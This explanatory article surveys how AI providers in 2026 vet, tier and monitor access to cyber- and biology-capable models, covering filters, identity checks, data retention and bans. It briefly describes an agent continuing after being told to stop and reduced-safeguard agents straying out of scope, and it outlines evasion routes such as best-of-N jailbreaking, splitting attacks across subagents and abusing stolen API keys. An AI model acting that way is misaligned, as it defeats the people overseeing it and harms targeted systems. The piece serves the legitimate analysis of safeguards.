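OpenAI will soon have few new fine-tuning jobs to check, because it is ending self-serve fine-tuning in three steps, listed on its page of retirement dates. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July it also excluded organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027.

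Fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini all shut down on 14 January 2027. A customer who fine-tunes one of them on the last possible day will normally have about a week to use the fine-tuned version, although OpenAI says it can sometimes arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown.

*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email in which OpenAI gave developers its reasons for the change. The company said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, that prompting was now cheaper and faster, and that it was seeing fewer uses that needed fine-tuning. This is plausible for many customers. A tutoring company that once needed hundreds of examples to get a patient tone can probably get it today from a paragraph in the system prompt.

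Whatever the motive, the closure removes a way to change the weights of OpenAI's hosted models. It also affects companies that need fine-tuning. Sawers cites Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells AI monitoring tools. Voss sees a small group of firms training models more than ever, while most now work on prompts, tools and tests. Firms that still want to train models can switch to another provider or an open-weight model, where they may face fewer checks.

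### Where customers can still fine-tune

Microsoft has the broadest fine-tuning offering of the large hosts. In May 2026, it made reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 generally available to customers it approves, while its other customers can fine-tune the older GPT-4.1 and o4-mini (Microsoft, 2026). In April, it expanded training for o4-mini to more than 13 of its cloud regions (Microsoft, 2026). Since late 2025, it has also offered fine-tuning of open-weight models, including Qwen3 32B, Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

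The most detailed list of checks at Google and Amazon comes from a November 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks. It reports that both services had safety measures but does not report how well they worked. In May 2026, Sawers reported that both services were still available.

| Host | Models customers could fine-tune | Conditions and date |
|---|---|---|
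| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, among others | Active existing customers only, until 6 January 2027 |
| Microsoft | GPT-5 | With Microsoft's approval, May 2026 |
| Microsoft | o4-mini | April 2026 |
| Microsoft | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Existing customers, February 2026 |
| Microsoft | Several open-weight models | December 2025 |
| Google (Vertex AI) | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite; Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite | November 2025 |
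| Amazon (Bedrock) | Claude 3 Haiku | November 2025 |

Retirements may already have shortened this list. As of mid-2026, Microsoft planned to retire the GPT-4.1 family on 14 October. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, says that customers can keep using fine-tuned models for some time after the base model retires, and that hundreds of customers have used fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. A fine-tuned model can therefore stay in service long after its provider has adopted better safeguards, so the provider needs to keep testing it.

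The companies' newest and most capable models are mostly missing from the list. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, was already an older and smaller model when the Future of Life Institute made its comparison. Microsoft requires approval for GPT-5, so it can reject applicants before any training starts.

A company that hosts open-weight models can run the same checks on jobs that use its servers. Microsoft's description of its safety evaluation names only GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4, so it's unclear whether Microsoft also evaluates the open-weight models it hosts. A rejected customer could download the same weights and train them elsewhere, and the Future of Life Institute found no tamper-resistant safeguards on any of the open-weight models it examined. A host's checks on open-weight models will therefore do more to help customers who weaken a model by accident than to stop a determined attacker.

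## Access tiers and who may have safeguards loosened

A penetration tester attacks computer systems with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses before a criminal does. Both may ask a hosted model for code that exploits a flaw, and a classifier that reads only their words can't tell them apart. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* calls it "a major challenge" to build cyber safeguards that are both strong and precise enough.

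Providers apply strict settings to everyone, then loosen them for people who prove their identity and show that their work requires it. OpenAI set out this approach in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026). Anthropic was already exempting some vetted customers from its weapons classifiers in May 2025. Its policy, reproduced in the *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), requires the company to show that other controls give "equivalent levels of assurance". These controls can include vetting, secure access, monitoring and an incident response plan.

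Even imperfect vetting can greatly reduce the share of malicious users. If 1,000 people want help writing exploits and 50 of them are malicious, a provider that approves 80% of the honest applicants and 2% of the malicious ones lets in 760 honest people and one malicious one. The malicious share falls from one in 20 to about one in 760, but the provider also turns away 190 honest people. These figures are invented, and the real ones depend on how easily a malicious applicant can look respectable.

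Exemptions may also help protect the safeguards that apply to everyone else. Anthropic argues that people have less reason to look for jailbreaks if they can apply for an exemption when a classifier blocks their legitimate work.

### Settings any customer can change

Customers can adjust some filters without being vetted. Microsoft's cloud runs content filters alongside OpenAI's models, and these filters rate violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm as safe, low, medium or high severity. By default, they block medium and high. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, as it stood in December 2025, every customer can change these thresholds, separately for requests and answers. The strictest setting also blocks low-severity content, and the loosest blocks only high.

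The chemistry tutoring company could therefore choose the strictest setting for sexual content, while a publisher of crime fiction could allow medium-severity violence. A developer can also specify a different filter configuration with each request, so one product could use stricter settings for children than for adults.

Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn a filter off or to have it label content without blocking it. Only "managed customers" could apply, and Microsoft was not accepting new ones, so most developers could not get the filters turned off.

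It seems odd, then, that any customer can switch off Microsoft's separate jailbreak detector without approval. The severity filters still run, but none of their four categories covers hacking.

It is reasonable to let customers adjust some filters themselves, because a poor setting mostly affects their own users. If the crime publisher sets its violence filter too loosely, its readers can complain or leave. But when a model helps somebody write a working exploit, the victims are strangers who never agreed to anyone's settings.

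### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

In April 2026, Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). They joined through Project Glasswing, an initiative to secure critical software. By June, Anthropic had expanded access to more than 200 companies and governments. Through a separate Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic loosened the safeguards on its less powerful Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams.

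On 6 October, Anthropic merged the two into a new Cyber Verification Program with three tiers. The help page for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, gives the rules.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it unlocks | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
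| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

All three tiers offer the same models, including Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5. The tier determines which kinds of work the safeguards allow.

Anthropic reviews every application for the Specialized tier with the US government. Even an applicant that runs a power grid has to show that it is authorised to test such systems and list the work it can't do with Red Team Access. Existing Glasswing members move into this tier, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026).

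Individuals must present a physical government photo ID, and Anthropic may also ask for a live selfie. Organisations must add their legal name, address and registration number. For the two upper tiers, they must also attest that they run background checks, control their staff's devices and restrict outbound network traffic. An attestation is only the applicant's word, so these requirements are probably better at binding honest firms than at exposing dishonest ones.

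Anthropic can enforce its rules on API keys more directly. An API key identifies a customer's account, so anyone who steals it can send requests as that customer. With Defense Access, keys must currently expire within seven days. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will stop allowing long-lived keys and will require phishing-resistant login. Applicants for the upper tiers attest that they replace keys at least every seven days, but the setup instructions for Anthropic's developer console require them to turn API keys off. Anthropic recommends replacing keys with a system that checks a program's identity and then gives it short-lived credentials.

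A weekly expiry limits the damage from a stolen key but doesn't prevent it. Someone who steals a key halfway through its life can still use it for three and a half days, and an automated attack could do a lot in that time.

Some uses stay forbidden in every tier. Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), damage in the physical world, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Approval for cybersecurity work does not loosen safeguards in other fields, such as biology. Members must let Anthropic retain their data unless they have an exemption.

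### How a small firm applies

A firm with six penetration testers that wants Claude's help writing exploits needs Red Team Access. If the firm is on Claude's Team plan, it must switch to an Enterprise or API account, because Team customers can get only Defense Access. One of its administrators then submits a single application for the whole firm, and nobody can edit it afterward.

An established firm can qualify with one proof in its own name. This could be an accreditation for security testing, such as CREST, or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. If the six-person firm has none of the accepted proofs, it must provide all of the following:

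- a business registration at least one year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the last 12 months

A firm that opened eight months ago would fail the one-year requirement, however good its testers were. It could still qualify if it had received a CVE credit in its own name for finding a software flaw. That seems a reasonable alternative, since finding a flaw is better evidence of skill than staying in business for a year. But Anthropic doesn't guarantee approval, even to applicants who meet the listed requirements.

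A decision on Red Team Access is likely to take more than two weeks because demand is high. While the firm waits, it can receive Defense Access if it qualifies, so its staff might be analysing malware within days. If Anthropic refuses Red Team Access, the firm can reapply after seven days.

After an application succeeds, the administrator has to set up a separate workspace, add only people from the team named in the application and turn off API keys there before the loosened settings take effect. Every administrator counts towards the limit of 75 users, and if an organisation exceeds it, all its workspaces lose the loosened settings until the number comes down.

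Even then, the tier covers only work on the penetration-testing firm's own systems. The firm needs separate approval to serve clients, which is most of its work.

Applying would have been easier for the firm a few months earlier. In September, Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026) notified one company that Claude would no longer block basic penetration testing and red teaming by default. (Red teaming means imitating an attacker to test an organisation's defences.) The old programme had a single level of access. Its replacement offers more powerful models, but the firm must pass the stricter Red Team review to use them for the same work.

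### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak, also started with individuals. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that in February 2026 OpenAI offered individuals automated identity checks, while organisations had only a limited partnership scheme. OpenAI added more tiers in April, and since August the programme has had two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

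The Blue tier is for defensive work such as analyzing malware and checking patches. OpenAI loosens the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models for Blue customers, but it keeps the standard safeguards on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Red customers get looser safeguards on those three models as well. They can also use GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained for security work, and apply separately for its successor, GPT-6 Cyber.

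The two companies restrict their lower tiers differently. Anthropic gives Defense customers its strongest models and relies on safeguards to separate defensive requests from offensive ones. OpenAI doesn't loosen its strongest general models for Blue customers. OpenAI's method depends less on a classifier judging each request correctly, but Anthropic's is more useful to an independent researcher, who can't apply for the upper tiers of either programme.

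Individuals applying for Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan, verify their identity and register a physical security key. OpenAI gave existing members until 1 October to meet these requirements. Organisations must complete a business check and, for Red, have their staff log in through a central company system. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* says that customers using GPT-6 Cyber through the API must normally connect from an approved list of internet addresses. This would stop a thief who had only the API key from using it from any other address.

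The looser settings are off until an administrator enables them for particular people or projects. For some newer models, including GPT-6.1 Terra, an API request must also specify them, or the standard safeguards apply. This should prevent a company from accidentally running its ordinary software with weaker safeguards.

OpenAI runs separate programmes for biology. Its Trusted Access for Biology Research gives vetted organisations access to general-purpose models for legitimate biological work. GPT-Rosalind is a family of specialised models with two tiers of its own:

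- **Rosalind Discovery** is for everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments. It uses a version of Rosalind 5.5 with its own safeguards and stricter monitoring.
- **Rosalind Research** is for work at the frontier of biology. It includes GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research and, for a limited set of approved organisations, GPT-6 Rosalind Research.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, organisations can apply for access if they have a business or enterprise agreement. Laboratories at US universities have a separate scheme, which doesn't include API access. Approval covers only internal work by authorised staff. The page describes no separate way for individuals to apply.

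OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks customers to confirm that they review staff access periodically, have channels for reporting misconduct and have named someone to watch for insider threats. Customers must also report suspected misuse within 24 hours. These rules address a weakness of vetting organisations, since a respectable university can still employ someone with bad intentions.

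### Loosening a classifier or changing the model

A provider can let more requests through by loosening the classifiers around a model or by training a new version that refuses less. Anthropic's cyber programme offers "reduced blocking classifiers" (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). OpenAI does both and has published a test comparing the results.

The test measures how often models respond to advanced security requests, such as chaining several exploits together or bypassing a login. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives these results:

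| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

OpenAI says that Blue access removes the system-level filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model can still refuse requests itself. Out of 1,000 test requests, Sol refused about 980, and the filters blocked about five of the remaining 20. Removing the filters would have unblocked only about five requests. The filters might also have blocked many of the requests that Sol refused, but the test can't show this.

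The result looks very different from that of Anthropic's 2025 test, in which classifiers provided nearly all the protection. Anthropic's testers disguised their requests to get past the model's refusals, whereas the example OpenAI shows is a plain request. A model that is very good at refusing plain requests may still need a classifier for disguised ones.

OpenAI's test also covers only advanced work, so it provides little evidence about how much Blue helps with ordinary defence. Blue should help more when the filters block a request that the model would otherwise have answered.

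Loosening a classifier is easier to undo than training a model to refuse less. The provider can loosen a classifier for one customer or one request without changing the weights, and the model's own refusals still provide some protection. A model trained to refuse less is a separate set of weights, and its weaker refusals affect everyone who can reach it. The provider can still run classifiers around it, but controlling access becomes much more important.

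Retraining a model can change more than what it refuses, and customers' fine-tuning can do the same. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits, but it did worse on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities. OpenAI attributes the worse result to shorter, less detailed reports. A security team might therefore want to use both models.

Models with reduced safeguards can also do harm without a malicious user. An agent might attack a system outside the agreed test, and OpenAI acknowledges that misalignment adds to the risk. It advises customers to run these models in isolated environments and check their actions. OpenAI trained its newest security model to stay within the scope that researchers set, according to *GPT‑6 Cyber*. This restriction is useful for a model that refuses little, because a penetration tester nearly always has permission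 to test only some systems.

### Customers approved by the government

The US government has also become involved in deciding who can use a new model at all. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol would at first be available only to "trusted partners" approved by the Trump administration. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports that there were roughly 20 partners, which OpenAI did not name. The announcement came two weeks after a government order led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5.

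OpenAI accepted the restriction but said this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default". It expected wider availability within weeks, and Sol is now one of its general models. An executive order earlier in June had created a framework for vetting the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Participation was supposed to be voluntary, and the details were unfinished.

In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the Trump administration was now dictating which companies could use the newest models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of CNBC's report, also quotes a White House official who denied that the government approves releases by private companies. Both accounts could be accurate, because officials could influence which customers get early access without formally approving the release.

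The administration finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large companies had seen the rules but open-source developers mostly had not. A coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the rules.

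By then companies were competing to join a "trusted partner" programme that gives members advanced models before the public gets them. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* says membership may be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America" and reports widespread confusion outside the administration about the programme.

A short period of early access for defenders makes sense if it lets them fix flaws before attackers get the same model. The government may also know about threats that a provider doesn't. But if the list has no public criteria, a rejected company can't tell what to correct. The six-person testing firm at least knows from Anthropic's help page which certificates and documents to collect.

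### Honest users who remain blocked

Strict default settings block a lot of legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates from leading models. Anthropic accepted the same drawback when it gave Fable 5 a large safety margin.

Approved users can still have requests refused. Security researchers with access to GPT-5.5-Cyber complained of persistent refusals, and OpenAI's test supports their complaint, since the model declined more than two in five advanced requests. Anthropic warns that members of its programme may still run into refusals and blocks on work that their tier allows.

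The providers can answer that access is improving and producing results. GPT-5.6-Cyber refused or otherwise failed to complete only 5% of the same requests. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic thinks the true number is much higher because it surveyed only some of the partners. This is good evidence that powerful models help defenders, but weaker evidence for access tiers, because nobody knows how many of those flaws the partners would have found with the standard safeguards on.

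### Small teams and the cost of proving trust

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that selective access has created a new centre of power in the security industry. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Large companies have staff who can lobby, and they are more likely to have the accreditations, managed devices and background checks that the upper tiers require. A gifted researcher working alone can't get Red Team Access or apply for Daybreak Red.

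Applicants also give up some privacy. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* reports that they must be willing to share extended personally identifying information. That could put off researchers who publish under a pseudonym, including some who have good reasons to avoid attention from criminals or their own governments.

Anthropic created a $35 million fund of credits for securing open-source software. OpenAI promised $1 billion in credits, and TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* lists community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers among the intended recipients. Credits make the models cheaper to use, but they don't help a team that fails the eligibility rules.

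Some teams don't need direct access to a powerful model. Anthropic's Claude Security service runs Mythos 5 in the background to scan a customer's code, then returns a description of each flaw and a suggested patch. The customer can't instruct Mythos to write an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky than letting users prompt the model. The service would suit a small hospital that wants its software fixed, but not a penetration-testing firm, whose clients pay it to show that an attack works.

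### The providers' discretion

Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI's biology terms let the company suspend a customer without a refund whenever it considers this necessary for safety or its business. OpenAI's criteria for Daybreak applicants include the ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is so broad that OpenAI could use it to justify approving almost anyone.

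If an approved account is used to attack a hospital, the provider should be able to suspend it immediately, without a hearing. But the need to act quickly does not justify making the suspension permanent without giving reasons or allowing an independent appeal.

The companies have a commercial interest in who gets access. Anthropic sells Claude Security and OpenAI sells Codex Security, so each may have to decide whether to give its best models to a competitor in the security business. Published criteria like Anthropic's limit the room for favouritism, but someone outside the company would still need to check that it applies them consistently.

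### Stolen and misused approvals

A malicious person who gets approved, or takes over an approved account, doesn't need a jailbreak to do what the tier allows. Anthropic considered both possibilities in its 2025 safeguards report and judged them unlikely. It said it monitored trusted customers' use, set security requirements for them and paid outside specialists to look for leaked keys, including on black markets.

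That was a judgement about a small group of manually vetted users. The new tiers let in many more people, and each adds some risk. If every user had a hypothetical, independent 1% chance of losing control of their account in a year, an organisation with 75 approved users would have a 53% chance of at least one such loss, compared with 22% for an organisation with 25. The calculation shows why Anthropic allows fewer approved users per organisation in its most permissive tier.

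There is already some evidence that people abuse special access. When Anthropic investigated distillation, most of the fraudulent accounts it found had come through routes such as its security research programmes. The people behind them wanted to copy the model rather than attack computers, but they had learned to look like the kinds of customers Anthropic wanted to help.

The help pages for Daybreak and the Cyber Verification Program don't give the number of applications the companies reject or the number of approved accounts they later suspend. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether the vetting is too strict, too loose or both. Publishing the totals quarterly would reveal very little to attackers and let honest applicants see whether a small firm has a realistic chance of approval.

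## Monitoring accounts and end users

A provider is more likely to catch a thief who has taken over an approved account if it compares the account's requests over time. For instance, it might notice that an account normally used to test a few company servers on weekday mornings has begun scanning foreign government networks through the night.

### What a single exchange leaves out

A safety classifier usually judges one exchange or one conversation. Monitoring can link a user's requests over several weeks, compare different users of the same app, and connect accounts that appear unrelated.

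Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, where an attacker tries hundreds of small changes to the same prompt until one gets through. A classifier scores each version separately and has to catch every one, while a monitoring system only has to recognise the series. The attacker's failed attempts make the series easier to recognise.

Sometimes no request looks harmful on its own. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. The people behind the accounts used ChatGPT to write code for automating logins, and to extract usernames, remove hyperlinks and format data for worksheets, which any office might need. But they also had it polish work reports that revealed how they thought about the operation's security,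 and alongside those reports the clerical requests look like part of the operation.

AI agents make it easier to split an attack into innocent-looking pieces. In its September threat report, Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group that targeted roughly 50 organisations. A lead agent divided the work among many subagents, and the group saved target lists and stolen credentials so that each session could resume where the last ended. A subagent checking whether one server responds looks like it is doing routine system administration.

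The same monitoring can detect a model that misbehaves even when no user is malicious. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that continues after someone has told it to stop, which monitoring can detect only with a record of the earlier instruction.

### Before the answer and after it

Checks made before an answer reaches the user can prevent harm, but they have to finish within seconds. Later review of stored logs can't stop the user from getting the answer, but it can use slower models, human judgement, and months of context if the provider keeps it.

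Monitoring users and screening answers can work together. If a user's earlier requests look suspicious, OpenAI may delay streaming while it runs extra checks on the next answer. If the answer fails those checks, the user gets no text. A suspicion too weak to justify a ban can still lead to closer screening.

Later review can stop an attack in progress only if it is quick. One criminal in Anthropic's report went from a stolen developer token to full administrative control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A team that read its logs once a week could ban the account and warn the victim, but the attacker would already have taken the data.

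### OpenAI's warnings and blocks

When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in 2025, it added a series of penalties for developers whose traffic looked dangerous. OpenAI sorts requests by risk. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach the high levels, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the high-risk requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model.

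Suppose one of the chemistry tutoring app's 20,000 students keeps asking how to make a nerve agent. If the app sends no safety identifiers, OpenAI can't tell which student is asking, because all of them use the same account. OpenAI warns the app's developer, who has about a week to find the student in its own records before every student loses the service.

With identifiers, OpenAI can delay that student's answers or, when it is highly confident of a violation, block the student's code. All later requests with that code return an error, but other users' requests still work. OpenAI may apply these restrictions for suspicious activity in biology and chemistry, though it says its criteria can change.

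OpenAI recommends identifiers but does not require them. Making them optional is reasonable for a tool that one employee uses, but it leaves a gap in monitoring large public apps. Developers also create the identifiers, so OpenAI depends on them to do it properly. If the tutoring company gives a student one identifier for text requests and another for voice sessions, OpenAI's block on the first will not cover the second. A blocked student could also open a new account with the tutoring company and receive a new identifier, so OpenAI tells developers to prevent this.

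OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual identifier. If it blocks an innocent student by mistake, the tutoring company's obvious remedy is to issue the student a new identifier. A dishonest developer would do the same to get around a justified block, and OpenAI would have trouble telling the two cases apart. An appeals process for individual users would be better for OpenAI, honest developers and their users.

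A week's notice is more useful to honest companies, which may need several days to trace a user and close the account, than to attackers. It does give an attacker who runs the whole organisation extra time, but OpenAI doesn't have to wait in every case. Its documentation allows it to limit access or block an account for suspicious activity.

### The conflict with zero data retention

Identifiers and log review both depend on the provider keeping records. Under zero data retention, classifiers can still block an exchange as it happens, but the provider cannot compare it with earlier ones.

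Zero retention has exceptions. Anthropic may keep prompts and answers for up to two years if its automated systems flag them, even for customers with zero retention, according to its *API and data retention*. OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, because the law requires it to report such material. These exceptions help only when a single exchange looks bad enough to trigger a flag.

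On 9 June 2026, the day it released Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* now lists versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. To use these models, a customer can turn on retention in one workspace and keep zero retention in its others.

Many banks, law firms and health companies objected. Some work under rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, so they wanted any human reviewer to be one of their own staff. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* also reports the complaint that a company has to notify all its customers and update contracts when it adds another vendor that holds its data.

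Anthropic replies that by default none of its employees can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and the system records each access in a log that the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic also says it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission. Its best argument is that some of the misuse it found involved credentials stolen from these customers, which are hard to detect without monitoring traffic.

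That argument should persuade a company worried about theft. It is less persuasive for a law firm, which may breach its duty to a client if an outsider reads a single privileged document, even if the outsider's employer carefully logs the access.

Anthropic's cyber programme has its own retention rule. At one stage, organisations with zero data retention could not join, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*. Today an organisation with an exemption for Fable or Mythos can use all the programme's models without retention, but only for internal work. Security firms that build defensive products for their own customers must keep retention on.

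Retention matters more for these members than for ordinary customers because the classifiers block less of what they do. If a team is exempt from retention, Anthropic has no stored record of its activity and relies mainly on the original vetting and the remaining real-time checks, so it should grant such exemptions sparingly.

### Leaving the data with the customer

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) is Anthropic's attempt to monitor customers over time without holding their data. Anthropic announced it in September 2026, after consulting more than 100 customers. Prompts and answers go into the customer's cloud storage, where the customer can encrypt them with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems then analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons.

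When the system detects a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. The case contains no prompts or responses (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). The team can look up the original conversations in its own storage, but staff at Anthropic and the cloud provider cannot.

EFS is available only as a public beta for eligible organisations, as Pogorelec reported on 25 November. It works on Anthropic's own platform and through Amazon and Google, with Microsoft's cloud to follow. According to Anthropic's help page for the cyber programme, eligible members will be able to store their own data once EFS is generally available.

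Customers give up some functions under EFS. Anthropic refuses new batch jobs, which process many requests together, and does not run its managed agents. It charges nothing for the safeguards, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage.

While EFS was in preparation, Anthropic offered eligible customers a temporary option to use Fable models for internal work with zero retention. Its classifiers still screen this traffic in real time, and Anthropic can withdraw the option if someone misuses it. But Anthropic had introduced retention because it thought checking each exchange separately was not enough for these models, so by its own reasoning the temporary option leaves a gap in monitoring.

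OpenAI took a different position in August. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it could serve its most advanced models safely to businesses without keeping their data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI was then testing with early customers. OpenAI planned to begin a wider rollout and publish a technical paper in September.

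OpenAI's system also analyses related interactions automatically, in storage that the customer controls or in OpenAI's storage under the customer's keys. The main difference is that the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. A customer who disagrees can share the relevant conversations.

Anthropic's announcement describes flags that go directly to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. If a thief is using a bank's key, the bank's security team can best tell that the traffic isn't the bank's. But if the customer is misusing the model, the warning goes to the people responsible for the misuse. Limiting EFS to eligible organisations reduces this risk, though a respectable company can still have a dishonest administrator.

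OpenAI's signal gives the provider a way to act in that situation, but OpenAI may have to judge a serious accusation from only a category and a severity score. An honest company could then have to disclose confidential work to restore its access, even though it wanted zero retention to avoid such disclosure.

### How much a ban slows an attacker

As a made-up example, suppose each of an attacker's attempts to get a harmful answer has a 1% chance of success. Each time an attempt fails, the provider has a 20% chance of noticing and banning the account.

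An attempt can then end in three ways. It succeeds 1% of the time, fails and leads to a ban 19.8% of the time, and fails without a ban the remaining 79.2%, in which case the attacker tries again. Only the first two outcomes end the series, so the chance that success comes first is:

P(success before a ban) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2) ≈ 0.048

An attacker with one account therefore has about a 4.8% chance of success. With *n* new accounts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 0.048)ⁿ, which reaches about one half at 14 accounts.

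An account lasts 4.8 attempts on average before the provider bans it, so 14 accounts allow about 67 attempts. An attacker who was never banned would need 69 for the same even chance of success. Bans hardly change the number of attempts required, but they force the attacker to find a new account after every five or so, and their value depends on how difficult that is.

The attacker can open 14 accounts in an afternoon if each takes only a disposable email address, but needs 14 accomplices or stolen identities if each requires a different person's identity document. Linking accounts also helps, because a provider that recognises the attacker's second account at signup can keep the chance of success at 5%.

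Better detection also helps. If the chance of a ban after each failure rises from 20% to 50%, the attacker's chance of success per account falls to 2%, and the attacker needs about 35 accounts for an even chance of succeeding. If the provider reviews the logs only after 50 attempts, however, the attacker has a 39% chance of succeeding before the review.

Real attackers would probably do better than these figures suggest, because they learn from failures and can reuse a method that works.

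### Bans and missed cases in 2026

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months. The total is a poor measure of dangerous use because it includes accounts banned for other reasons, such as using Claude from an unsupported country, and because one person can open thousands of accounts.

Investigators can study far fewer serious cases in detail. A separate Anthropic analysis covered 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic had banned many more, but only these had enough evidence for a thorough assessment of the attackers' techniques.

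Some bans are mistakes. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11 for every 100 appeals. The share of all bans that were wrong could be lower, because fraudsters with thousands of disposable accounts have little reason to appeal, or higher, because some honest users probably never appeal.

The clearest example of the fresh-account problem is a campaign to harvest Claude's outputs, which Anthropic attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, and the operators quickly moved their traffic to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace such accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them one at a time. When it sees signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale, it can require users to prove their identity, and it bans those who don't.

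Identity checks do not stop someone who steals an API key from a legitimate customer. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of links to the ShinyHunters extortion group used one stolen key for roughly three weeks. In that time, they broke into a French retail chain and continued an attack on a nonprofit.

A French-speaking hacktivist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, rotating them so that the traffic blended in with the owners' own. They broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, which included European political parties and media organisations. Three weeks and a month are periods of use and may not exactly match how long Anthropic took to detect the misuse, since a key's owner can also notice the theft and cancel the key. Even so, both are far too long when a break-in can take three hours.

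These two cases support Anthropic's argument for monitoring business customers over time. They also support its cyber programme's requirement for short-lived credentials, because a key that expired after seven days would have cut both campaigns short unless the attackers could steal replacements.

Threat reports cover only operations that someone found, so readers cannot work out from them what share was missed. Anthropic was not always the first to find them. It identified a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from investigators at INPACT and its All Eyes on Wagner project. The operators had used Claude to write daily material for a radio station, and much of it looked like the work of an ordinary local journalist. Anthropic removed the account and built automated detection based on the operators' behavior.

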